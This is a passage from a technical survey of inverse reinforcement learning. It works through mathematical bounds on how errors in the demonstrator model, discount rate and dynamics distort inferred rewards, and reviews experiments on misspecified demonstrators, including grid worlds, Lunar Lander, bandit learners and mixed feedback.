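The new bound is no more useful than the old one for an error of 0.01, but it falls much faster. When it is combined with the direct argument, the square root disappears:

$$\|\bar\theta-\theta^*\|_2\;\le\;\frac{W}{2\sqrt c}.$$

The reward error is therefore at most proportional to the error in the dynamics or the discount rate. The corollaries of Hong and colleagues give a weaker bound, proportional to the square root of that error.

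### Where the guarantee runs out

This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which show that any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, can leave a STARC distance of at least 0.5. The result assumes strong log-concavity ($c > 0$), which requires every change in the parameters to change the policy. Potential shaping and successor redistribution leave the policy unchanged, so the likelihood is flat in those directions and $c$ is zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for linear rewards, the flat directions are exactly the ones that no amount of behaviour can reveal. Strong log-concavity also makes Hong and colleagues' separate assumption of a unique best-fitting reward unnecessary, because a loss that curves upward everywhere has only one minimum.

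The guarantee can be useless in practice even when $c$ is not exactly zero. One example is the agent that can go from $s_0$ to $s_2$ directly or by a detour through $s_1$. The demonstrator discounts at 0.96, the learner assumes 0.95, and the direct route is worth 0. For the two steps of the detour, the learner considers only rewards that are a multiple $\theta$ of some fixed pair. The table shows how the choice of pair affects the result.

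| Rewards for the two steps at $\theta=1$ | Detour's advantage at 0.95 | Detour's advantage at 0.96 | Inferred $\theta$ if the truth is 1 | Curvature near indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 0.525 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.069 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.0006 |
| 0.955 and −1 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −1 | 0.000006 |
| 0.95 and −1 | 0 | −0.01 | none fits | 0 |

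As the pair approaches 0.95 and −1, which is pure potential shaping at the learner's discount rate, the curvature falls towards zero and the same small error in the discount rate causes larger and larger errors in the inferred reward.

With rewards of 0.955 and −1, the learner gets the sign of $\theta$ wrong. Suppose the true value of $\theta$ is 20, so the detour gives a reward of 19.1 and then −20. The demonstrator takes it 47.5 percent of the time and the model predicts 52.5 percent, a KL divergence of only 0.005. The learner infers $\theta=-20$, so the inferred reward is the exact opposite of the true one. The theorem still holds, and its bound is within a fraction of a percent of the squared error of 1,600.

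Skalse and Abate's result about nearly indifferent demonstrators has a different explanation, because the curvature there can be as high as 0.25. Mistaking a preference of −0.02 for one of 0.02 gives a squared error of only 0.0016, which is within the bound, even though the STARC distance is 1. A larger $c$ cannot rule this out, but the learner gets the sign right whenever the true preference is larger in magnitude than the bound on the error.

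The learner can increase $c$ by observing the demonstrator in more than one environment. The likelihoods multiply, so the curvatures add, and a direction that is flat in one environment may be steep in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore requests the next demonstration in the environment that adds the most curvature where the learner has the least. In one experiment with a correct demonstrator model, the learner received 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. Its worst loss was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from a single environment, and 0.029 when it could choose among ten. If a new environment depends on a direction that was flat in all the old ones, some loss can remain however many demonstrations the learner collects.

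A wrong model adds some divergence in each new environment, so extra environments help only if they add more curvature than error. In the detour example, they easily would. Suppose the demonstrator starts in $s_1$ and can either continue to $s_2$ or stop and receive nothing. The true reward for continuing is −20, so the demonstrator will almost always stop. The reward inferred from the detour is 20, which predicts that the demonstrator will almost always continue, so a single observation would be enough to reject it.

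## How large is the error when probabilities and rewards are kept within limits?

Under the maximum causal entropy model, the logarithm of a policy is a reward that fits that policy. This gives an explicit bound on the STARC distance, which the curvature argument did not control. The bound is useful only if no action is too rare and the part of the reward that affects the ranking of policies is not too small.

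### The logarithm of a policy is a reward

As Cao and colleagues' formula showed, every reward that fits a policy $\pi$ equals $\alpha\log\pi$ plus potential shaping, averaged over next states.

Let $\pi^{\mathrm{pred}}=f(R^*)$ be the policy that the model predicts for the true reward, and $\pi^{\mathrm{obs}}=g(R^*)$ the policy that the demonstrator really follows. The learner infers a reward $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R)=\pi^{\mathrm{obs}}$. Applying the formula to both policies and subtracting gives

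$$\hat R-R^*=\alpha\big(\log\pi^{\mathrm{obs}}-\log\pi^{\mathrm{pred}}\big)+\text{shaping}.$$

The STARC calculation removes the shaping with an orthogonal projection, which never makes a vector longer. If both policies give every action a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, the slope of the logarithm between their probabilities is at most $1/p_{\min}$. Therefore

$$\|c(\hat R)-c(R^*)\|_2\;\le\;\alpha\,\|\log\pi^{\mathrm{obs}}-\log\pi^{\mathrm{pred}}\|_2\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{p_{\min}}\,\|\pi^{\mathrm{obs}}-\pi^{\mathrm{pred}}\|_2 .$$

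The next step divides each $c(R)$ by its length. A standard result on normalised vectors, the Dunkl–Williams inequality, then gives

$$d^{\,\mathrm{STARC}}(\hat R,R^*)\;\le\;\frac{\|c(\hat R)-c(R^*)\|_2}{\|c(\hat R)\|_2+\|c(R^*)\|_2}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{p_{\min}}\cdot\frac{\|\pi^{\mathrm{obs}}-\pi^{\mathrm{pred}}\|_2}{\|c(\hat R)\|_2+\|c(R^*)\|_2}.$$

(These lengths treat the reward as a function of state and action. If rewards for different next states count separately, random transitions can lengthen the vectors by up to the square root of the number of next states.)

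The learner does not know $c(R^*)$, but the bound still holds without that term in the denominator. The learner can compute the length of $c(\hat R)$ from the reward it has inferred.

The distance here uses the learner's discount rate and transition function, because these determine which changes count as shaping. If the demonstrator plans with a different discount rate, the mismatch counts as policy error, which can be large. In the detour example, suppose the two steps give 96 and then −100. A demonstrator with a discount rate of 0.96 is indifferent and takes the detour half the time. At the learner's rate of 0.95, the detour is worth 1, so the model predicts that the demonstrator takes it 73 percent of the time. The bound is based on the error in the policy, so it does not contradict the theorem that any error in the discount rate can leave a STARC distance of 0.5.

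### Why both limits are needed

The table compares pairs of policies over three actions in one state, with $\alpha=1$. Total variation measures the difference between the policies, and the bound is the last expression above.

| Chances of the three actions | Total variation | Smallest probability | Length of the shorter $c(R)$ | Bound | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% and 50%, 29.1%, 20.9% | 0.009 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
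| 90%, 9.9%, 0.1% and 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.009 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.107 |
| 99.9%, 0.1%, 0.0001% and 99.9%, 0.0001%, 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 9.8 | 72 | 0.5 |
| 33.7%, 33.3%, 33.0% and 33.0%, 33.3%, 33.7% | 0.007 | 0.33 | 0.014 | 1.01 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same total variation, but the reward error is three times as large when one action is rare. Raising the third action's probability tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, raises its inferred reward by 2.3 relative to the first action. The bound of 1.6 is useless here because no STARC distance exceeds 1. It is too large because it uses the logarithm's slope at 0.1 percent all the way up to 1 percent. Using the difference in logarithms directly gives a bound of 0.28, against a true distance of 0.107.

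In the third row, the rewards are about (13.8, 6.9, 0) and (13.8, 0, 6.9). The same action is best under both, but the order of the other two is reversed. Doubling both rewards makes the second-best action about a thousand times rarer, so the policies become nearly identical while the STARC distance stays at 0.5. A minimum reward size cannot prevent this, because the rewards are already large.

The last row shows what happens when the rewards have no minimum size. The two rewards are (0.01, 0, −0.01) and its opposite, and every action has a probability of about a third. The Dunkl–Williams inequality is always an equality for opposite rewards, so the factor cannot be made smaller. The whole bound exceeds the true distance by only 1 percent. The theorem on continuous models is based on this case.

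A limit on the smallest probability is also a limit on how large the reward can be relative to $\alpha$. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the soft scores in a state differ by at most $\Gamma$ and there are $k$ actions, every action has a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(k-1)\,e^{\Gamma/\alpha}} .$$

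With three actions, $\Gamma=4$ and $\alpha=1$, the minimum probability is 0.9 percent. In a long task, however, each score is a sum of rewards over many steps, so a modest cap on each reward may guarantee only a very small minimum.

### Weighting actions by how often they occur

The factor $1/p_{\min}$ is large because the Euclidean length gives rare actions the same weight as common ones. Belomestny and colleagues instead weight each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits it. This greatly reduces the effect of rare actions, and the error then depends only logarithmically on $p_{\min}$.

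The reason is an inequality between squared logarithms and the KL divergence. For $x\ge 0$,

$$x^2\le (x+2)\,(x-1+e^{-x}),$$

and for negative $x$ the factor 2 is enough in place of $x+2$. Put $x=\log(\pi^{\mathrm{obs}}/\pi^{\mathrm{pred}})$ and average over the demonstrator's actions. The average of $x-1+e^{-x}$ is exactly the KL divergence, so if the model gives every action at least $p_{\min}$,

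$$\|\hat R-R^*\|_w^2\;\le\;\alpha^2\Big(\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}}+2\Big)\,d^{\,\mathrm w}(\pi^{\mathrm{obs}},\pi^{\mathrm{pred}}).$$

On the left, a projection that uses the same weights has removed the shaping from both rewards. The weighted policy divergence from the previous section is on the right. Unlike the bound in that section, this one does not require a minimum curvature.

In the second row of the table, the demonstrator follows the first policy and the model predicts the second. The divergence is 0.0071, so the bound on the weighted error is 0.22. The actual weighted error is 0.08, compared with 1.92 when all actions count equally. The inferred reward for the rare action is as wrong as before, but it adds little to the weighted error because the demonstrator takes that action once in a thousand times. This weighting is reasonable if someone uses the reward only where the demonstrator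 acted. In a new environment, the rare action may be one of the few available, and then the error in its reward matters in full.

Belomestny and colleagues use this weighting to choose one reward among all those that fit, namely the shortest. They also bound what happens when the learner removes shaping with a slightly wrong transition function. The chosen reward then moves by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|\tau-\hat\tau\|\;\alpha\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}},$$

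where the norm measures the largest effect of the error on expected next values. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=1$, $p_{\min}=0.01$ and an error of 0.001, this is 0.08. The bound covers this one reward and no other that fits, so the theorem on wrong dynamics still stands.

Other ways of choosing a reward can amplify the error. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action, such as doing nothing, at zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this to any known average of the rewards in each state. Its method, GenPQR, first estimates the policy with an ordinary classifier and then finds the shaping that satisfies the constraint by solving a linear equation. Errors in the log-probabilities can grow by a factor of

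$$1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $C\ge1$ measures how poorly the data cover the states and actions that the constraint uses. With perfect coverage and $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 10.

For example, suppose that doing nothing keeps the agent in its current state. If the learner overestimates the log-probability of doing nothing in one state by 0.1, the potential there must fall by $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$ to keep the reward for doing nothing at zero. The inferred reward for entering that state from elsewhere then rises by 0.9. Most of this error is shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour in the original environment but can change it in another.

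The constraint also works badly if it relies on an action that the demonstrator seldom takes. In one experiment, as the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, observations of this reference action fell from about 6,400 to 800. An older method that learns only from those observations ended with a mean squared reward error above 4, while GenPQR, which uses the transitions from all actions, stayed below 0.5.

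The guarantee for GenPQR converts the KL divergence into an error in log-probabilities with a factor of $\sqrt{2/p_{\min}}$. The inequality above uses a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/p_{\min})+2}$ instead. When the smallest probability, $p_{\min}$, is 1 percent, the factors are 14 and 2.6.

### Curvature as the general constant

Many learners describe the reward with a few parameters $\theta$ instead of inverting the policy action by action. For these learners, the constant that links policy error to reward error is the curvature of $V^*(\theta)$, the highest total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve under $\theta$. If the reward is a sum of features weighted by $\theta$, the first derivative of $V^*$ gives the feature totals that the best policy accumulates. The second derivative, which is the curvature, gives how quickly those totals change with $\theta$.

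In the two-action example, $V^*(\theta)=\alpha\log(1+e^{\theta/\alpha})$ has second derivative $p(1-p)/\alpha$. Dividing this by $\alpha$ gives the curvature of the log-likelihood. The second derivative of $V^*$ is zero along shaping directions, where the likelihood is also flat.

The same second derivative also measures the cost of an inferential error. Suppose an agent follows the model's policy for $\hat\theta$ when the true parameters are $\theta^*$. For small errors, it loses about

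$$\tfrac12\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\nabla^2V^*(\theta^*)\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$$

of reward and entropy bonus combined. If the demonstrator is indifferent and the learner infers a preference of 0.04, the loss is $\tfrac12\times0.25\times0.0016=0.0002$. A demonstrator's behaviour is therefore uninformative about exactly those parts of the reward that make no difference in that environment. An agent that ignores the entropy bonus and maximises the inferred reward can lose much more.

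*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a minimum for the curvature, using formulas from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. Along every direction that affects behaviour, the curvature is at least

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mu_{\min}\,\Delta^2 .$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the demonstrator reaches any given state at a given step and takes any given action there. $\Delta$ describes the environment and the features. Any reward change of length 1 along such a direction makes some available action better or worse by at least $\Delta$, relative to the average action in its state. For a demonstrator who picks A over B 99 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is within 1 percent of the true curvature if $\Delta$ is evaluated for that demonstrator. The limit on the error therefore depends on the smallest action probability here too, now multiplied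 by the chance of reaching the state.

### Several environments

Observing the demonstrator in more environments adds curvature, but if two environments differ only slightly, some directions may have very little curvature even if none is exactly flat.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this in an example with two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75 percent whichever action is taken, so the demonstrator acts at random. In the second, that probability is 25 percent, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$.

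For any positive $\beta$, the two environments satisfy the rank condition that determines the reward up to a constant. But with $\beta=0.01$, a discount rate of 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, the demonstrator in state 0 avoids the inferior action only 50.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent under the opposite reward. A model error of less than half a percentage point in the second environment alone would make the opposite reward fit perfectly.

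The mistake is costly in a third environment, where state 1 is permanent and an agent in state 0 can choose to stay or to move there. An agent with the true reward moves 79 percent of the time at each step. With the opposite reward it moves 4 percent of the time and loses 4.81 of a possible 16.2 in reward and entropy bonus. (The published formula for the third environment has the wrong state in it. This version reproduces the published loss.)

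Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The shaping directions of each environment form a flat subspace of the space of rewards. All these subspaces contain the constant rewards, which never affect behaviour. Set those aside, and let $\theta_2$ be the smallest remaining angle between the subspaces of two environments. If the inferred reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true one in each environment, after the removal of that environment's shaping, then up to a constant the two rewards differ by at most

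$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sin(\theta_2/2)} .$$

Each of the two environments confines the reward to a strip of half-width $\epsilon$ around a line. The strips cross, and their overlap gets longer as the lines get closer to parallel. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the error is at most 0.02 when the lines cross at 60 degrees and at most 0.57 when they cross at 2 degrees. In the two-state example, this angle shrinks in proportion to $\beta$.

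Model error can affect this bound through $\epsilon$. If the inferred reward fits both policies exactly, the logarithmic inversion limits $\epsilon$ to $\alpha$ times the error in the log-probabilities. With a wrong model, there may be no such reward. The learner must then use one that fits only approximately, and the misfit adds to $\epsilon$.

A single environment is enough to infer a reward if the reward is limited in size and will be used in a similar environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss from unresolved shaping is then at most proportional to the square of the largest distance between any two allowed rewards, times the squared sine of the largest angle between the environments. A tighter limit on rewards therefore lowers this bound.

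Their fully explicit constants are too large to use. The guarantee for two environments multiplies the demonstrators' apparent suboptimality under the inferred reward by a constant that contains

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2R_{\max}}{\alpha(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

In the two-state example, with rewards capped at 1, the whole constant exceeds $10^{18}$. The exponential arises because an action can become very rare when rewards accumulate over many steps. For demonstrators who maximise Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, probabilities fall more slowly and the constant grows only as a power of $R_{\max}/\alpha$, but it still exceeds $10^{12}$ in this example. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case.

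Their experiments are more encouraging. Two demonstrators crossed a grid, each with wind from a different direction, and stronger wind increased the angle between their environments. As the angle grew, the inferred reward came closer to the true one and performed better under a third wind direction and with rearranged controls.

Choosing the environments can help much more than adding demonstrations. In one test in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an active learner that could choose among 100 mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The active learner often chose mazes with no reachable goal. A noisily rational agent moves at random in such a maze, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. The demonstrators in these mazes followed the assumed model exactly.

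### When the demonstrator follows a nearby reward

An appendix to the same paper allows some misspecification. It assumes that the demonstrator behaves in every environment exactly as the model predicts for some parameters $\tilde\theta$ near the true $\theta^*$. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ be the most that the demonstrator's own policy loses under the true reward in any of the training environments. After enough demonstrations, the loss of the learned policy in such an environment is, up to a constant factor, at most

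$$(\text{a term that shrinks with more demonstrations})\;+\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}} .$$

More demonstrations cannot remove the second term. If only the temperature is wrong, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ grows with the square of the temperature's relative error, so it is a quarter as large for a 5 percent error as for a 10 percent error.

"Near" has a strict meaning in this result. The distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$, ignoring flat directions, must be at most

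$$\frac{\alpha}{H(H+1)\,B},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $B$ the largest length of a feature vector. In a one-step task with $\alpha=B=1$, this allows a distance of 0.5. In the paper's own experiments, $H=100$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $B=1$, so the limit is about 0.000005, for parameter vectors of length up to 1. A temperature error of 0.001 percent would already exceed it for a reward of length 1. The limit comes from a cautious estimate of how fast the curvature can change, so the conclusion may hold more widely, but the theorem does not show that.

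The assumption also requires $\tilde\theta$ to be the same in every environment. This may hold for a person who overvalues speed, but it usually fails for someone with a false belief about the dynamics, because the same belief can make them too cautious in one environment and too bold in another.

### Penalties on the reward

A learner can also create curvature where the data provide none by penalising large or unlikely rewards, as in the bound from *Beyond Imitation*.

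Suppose the learner in the two-action example adds the penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$ to the average negative log-likelihood, with $\mu=0.1$. Without this penalty, the habit that raises the chance of A from 98.9 to 99.9 percent changes the inferred preference by 2.41, from 4.50 to 6.91. With it, the change is 0.04, from 1.59 to 1.63. The estimate is much less sensitive to the habit, but it is also far too low. A preference of 1.59 predicts that the demonstrator will choose A 83 percent of the time, while the observed rate is 98.9 percent.

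The bound in *Beyond Imitation* measures error relative to the reward that minimises the penalty. If the penalty is $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|r-r_0\|^2$, where $r_0$ is the learner's initial guess, that reward is $r_0$ whatever the demonstrator wants. The proof assumes that the final policy matches the demonstrator's, which can then happen only if $r_0$ already explains the behaviour. Otherwise, the learner stops at a compromise between $r_0$ and the data, and the penalty keeps that compromise stable.

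A penalty does not correct an error in direction either. In the detour whose two steps give 0.955 and −1 times $\theta$, a true value of 20 led the learner to infer −20. A penalty with $\mu=0.001$ shrinks the estimate to −0.12. This reduces its distance from the true value from 40 to about 20, but the sign is still wrong and the STARC distance is still 1. A learner with good prior knowledge could centre the penalty on a positive guess, but the correct sign would then come from that guess.

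### What more data can and cannot fix

So far the learner has known the demonstrator's policy exactly. With a finite sample, it has only an estimate $\hat\pi$, and the reward error has two parts:

$$\|c(\hat R)-c(R^*)\|_2\;\le\;\underbrace{\alpha\,\|\log\hat\pi-\log\pi^{\mathrm{obs}}\|_2}_{\text{statistical}}\;+\;\underbrace{\alpha\,\|\log\pi^{\mathrm{obs}}-\log\pi^{\mathrm{pred}}\|_2}_{\text{behavioural}} .$$

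Belomestny and colleagues study the statistical part when states are points in a $d$-dimensional space and the soft scores vary smoothly. If the scores have smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives that exist), their estimate from $N$ observations has a squared reward error of order

$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. They measure it with the weighted length. In two dimensions with $\beta=2$, halving the reward error takes 8 times as much data. In ten dimensions it takes 128 times as much. Consecutive observations from one trajectory resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than $N$ by a factor that depends on how quickly the demonstrator's behaviour forgets its starting point.

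They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent. For any method, some smooth reward leads to an expected squared error of at least a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\alpha^2k}{N}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions. This holds even if the model is correct and someone tells the learner which shaping to use. The difficulty therefore comes from estimating the policy and not from the ambiguity of the reward. Rewards with a fixed number of parameters escape this limit and allow a squared error of order $1/N$.

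The behavioural part of the error does not shrink as $N$ grows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separates it from errors that arise because the learner's classifier or regression cannot represent the right function. A more flexible classifier can remove these errors, and comparing its predictions with new data shows whether it has. No such test can reveal the behavioural part in a single environment, because any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly what the maximum causal entropy model predicts for some reward. A strongly biased demonstrator can therefore fit the model as perfectly as an unbiased one.

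## Do small model errors do this much damage in experiments?

Small model errors did not do this much damage in the most direct tests so far. Hong and colleagues varied the gap between the demonstrator and the model, and found that the inferred reward got steadily worse as the gap grew, without sudden jumps. They measured model error with weighted policy divergence and reward error with squared parameter distance.

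### Overconfident and short-sighted demonstrators

The first tests use three grids of 8 by 4 squares with walls and lava. The agent can head for a distant goal worth $\theta$, whose true value is 3, or a closer waypoint worth 1. It can move in four directions or stay put, and 30 percent of the time it moves in a direction it did not choose. The waypoint is in a different place in each grid. The grids are small enough for Hong and colleagues to calculate the demonstrator's policy exactly, so the results contain no sampling error.

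One demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping and takes dangerous routes to the goal too readily. Another discounts the future too steeply and prefers the waypoint. The learner assumes a noisily rational demonstrator without either bias and picks the best-fitting $\theta$ from 64 values between 1 and 4.

A simplified version shows why the error grows smoothly. Suppose the true reward for reaching the goal is $\theta=3$, the route succeeds 60 percent of the time, and failure earns nothing. If the demonstrator believes the route succeeds 66 percent of the time, they act as if it were worth $0.66\times3=1.98$. The learner uses the true odds, so it infers $\theta=1.98/0.6=3.3$. If the demonstrator instead believes the chance is 61 percent, the learner infers 3.05.

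Hong and colleagues report that in all three grids, the reward error grows more and more slowly (sub-linearly) as the policy divergence increases. In one grid, a false belief about slipping caused the largest reward error, but it also changed the policy most. The policy divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

Part of the flattening may come from the limited range of $\theta$. In the simplified version, the learner already infers 4 when the demonstrator believes the chance of success is 80 percent, and greater overconfidence cannot raise the estimate further. The trend is also only a loose test of the theorem that bounds the squared error by a multiple of the divergence. That bound is a straight line through the origin with slope $2/c$. Some flattening curves stay below such a line, but a square-root curve rises above any such line near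 zero. Without a value for $c$, the slope is unknown, so the plots cannot show how close the errors come to the bound.

### Lunar Lander and ten human players

The next tests use Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter is the pad's horizontal position, and the learner considers 32 positions across the screen. Actions are continuous and set how hard each engine fires. The assumed model of the demonstrator is a neural network trained to land well. The learner sees 10,000 recorded actions, and Hong and colleagues repeated each test with ten such datasets.

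One demonstrator misjudges how much sideways acceleration the engines produce and does not move far enough to reach the pad. The other is a network whose training stopped early, which stands in for a person still learning the game. Both gave the same sub-linear trend as the grids.

Hong and colleagues also had ten people play a version with discrete actions, and trained a network to imitate their pooled recordings. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated this network as the true demonstrator, and gave the learner a model that followed the network with probability $\lambda$ and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As they raised $\lambda$ in steps, the reward error fell. It also fell when they kept the near-optimal model fixed and moved the demonstrator towards it instead.

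The mixture gives every action at least $\lambda$ times its true probability, so the KL divergence is at most $-\log\lambda$, or 0.11 when $\lambda=0.9$. Raising $\lambda$ improves the model evenly, in every state and for every reward at once. A researcher who adds short-sightedness to a model but overlooks the players' trouble with gravity would improve it less evenly.

### What these tests leave out

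The learner had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so no two candidate rewards differed by potential shaping or successor redistribution. The ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's theorems on wrong discount rates and dynamics therefore could not arise, even though Hong and colleagues tested both kinds of error. The candidate values were also about 0.05 apart in the grids and 0.03 apart in Lunar Lander, so rounding could hide the smallest errors.

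The spikes in Hong and colleagues' worst-case theorem require continuous actions, but the grids and the human test used discrete ones. The clone also combines data from ten people, which blurs any habits unique to one of them.

Experiments in which model errors do little damage cannot refute a worst-case theorem. They could show that harmful errors are rare, but only if the researchers sampled from the errors that people make. Hong and colleagues chose their biases in advance, and all of them change behaviour smoothly. Even if their five kinds of demonstrator were a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

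### When the model has the wrong kind of bias

Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality can cost more than the irrationality itself. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function, which an experimenter needs in order to score the inference. (Hong and colleagues got around this by giving their players a task with a known goal.)

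The main tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 candidate rewards. The score was the log loss, $-\log P(\theta^*\mid\text{data})$, which is low when the learner gives the true reward a high probability. A learner that ignores the data and treats all 64 rewards as equally likely scores $\log 64\approx4.16$.

When the learner knew the demonstrator's bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias could make behaviour more informative about the reward than perfect rationality would. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 for guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the loss fell to 0.690.

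Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=10$ whatever the true bias. This raised the loss much more than changing from one bias to another did, and the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the data. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The learner infers that the far reward cannot be much larger.

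A learner can do worse than guessing because it counts each repetition of the same model error as new evidence. Suppose two rewards are equally likely and the demonstrator keeps taking an action that the model considers $e\approx2.7$ times as likely under the wrong reward. Guessing gives a log loss of 0.69. After three such actions the learner's loss is $\log(1+e^3)\approx3.05$, and after thirty it is about 30.

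These model errors were large, although Chan and colleagues do not express them as a distance between policies. At the level of optimism that was most informative when the learner knew about it, a person multiplies the odds of an outcome by 24 if it is better by 1, which raises a 50 percent chance to 96 percent. All the simulated people except the noisy one also took their preferred action every time. If that action is worse than the alternative by 0.5, the Boltzmann model gives it a probability of 0.7 percent. The KL divergence in that case is 5.0, about 25,000 times the divergence for a habit that raises a 50 percent chance to 51 percent.

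Smaller errors did less harm. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. The learner also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results fit the trend Hong and colleagues found, but they also don't show what happens as the model error approaches zero.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

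Hong and colleagues' half-trained demonstrator did not improve during the recording. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies one who does, such as a gambler trying out several slot machines. An observer sees the gambler's choices but not the payouts, and infers how much better the gambler currently thinks one machine is than another. These beliefs may be wrong, so inferring them is not the same as inferring the true reward.

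In the reference model, the gambler has an estimate $\mu_a$ of each machine's average payout, with uncertainty $\sigma_a$, and chooses machine $a$ with probability

$$q_a=v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

Here $v$ is a fixed increasing function and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can invert this formula to find the believed advantage of machine $b$ over machine $a$:

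$$\mu_b-\mu_a=v^{-1}(q_b)\,\sigma_b-v^{-1}(q_a)\,\sigma_a .$$

The gambler's uncertainty about each machine depends on how often they have tried it and how uncertain they were at the start. The observer can count the tries but has to assume the starting uncertainty, or prior. Petriconi and colleagues tested wrong priors with four machines over 2,000 rounds, multiplying the assumed prior variance of one machine by a factor between 0.25 and 4. The resulting errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the gambler played. They were worst when the wrong prior was for the best machine, because every comparison involves that machine.

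When the true prior variance and the payout variance are both 1, the correct uncertainty after $N$ tries is $1/\sqrt{1+N}$. An observer who assumes four times the prior variance uses $1/\sqrt{0.25+N}$ instead, which is too high by 100 percent before the first try, 26 percent after one, 4 percent after ten and 0.4 percent after a hundred. More observations remove this error because the gambler's prior matters less and less to their choices, but they would not remove an error about a permanent habit of the gambler.

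Petriconi and colleagues also tested observers that had the wrong function $v$ or assumed the wrong learning algorithm for the gambler. The resulting errors were moderate, but the test leaves out the hardest cases. It counts only rounds in which the chosen machine and the reference machine each have a probability of at least 40 percent. It also drops every run in which the model is wrong about a machine's probability by 20 percentage points or more at any point. For one pairing of algorithm and model with eight machines, only three of 100 runs qualified.

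The 40 percent threshold keeps the inversion stable. If $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $v^{-1}$ magnifies a small error in a probability about 2.6 times when the probability is 40 percent and about 38 times when it is 1 percent. Small errors in the probabilities of rare actions are therefore greatly magnified, as in the maximum causal entropy model.

### Wrong noise levels in several kinds of feedback

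*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tests a learner that combines four kinds of simulated feedback: preferences between two stretches of behaviour, demonstrations, ratings, and signals to stop. For each kind, the learner assumes how noisy or sensitive the person is, and the researchers made that assumption badly wrong. If one stretch of behaviour is better by 1 per step, the learner assumes a 99.3 percent chance that the person prefers it, but the true chance is 50.2 percent. After a typical amount of bad behaviour, it assumes an 86 percent chance that a supervisor intervenes at each step, but the true chance is 10 percent.

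The table gives results from a grid with a cliff. A score of 100 means the policy trained on the inferred reward does about as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it does no better than random.

| Kind of feedback | Used alone, right assumption | Used alone, wrong assumption | All four kinds, wrong only about this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 59.2 | 46.9 | 90.3 |
| Demonstrations | 80.4 | 15.0 | 38.1 |
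| Ratings | 41.1 | 29.6 | 100 |
| Stop signals | 84.1 | 29.0 | 100 |

With wrong assumptions about all four, the score was 43.2. In two other grids, the combined learner again kept at least 90 percent of its normal score when its assumptions about preferences, ratings or stop signals were wrong, but when those about demonstrations were wrong it kept 50 percent in one grid and 73 percent in the other. Each figure is an average of ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points.

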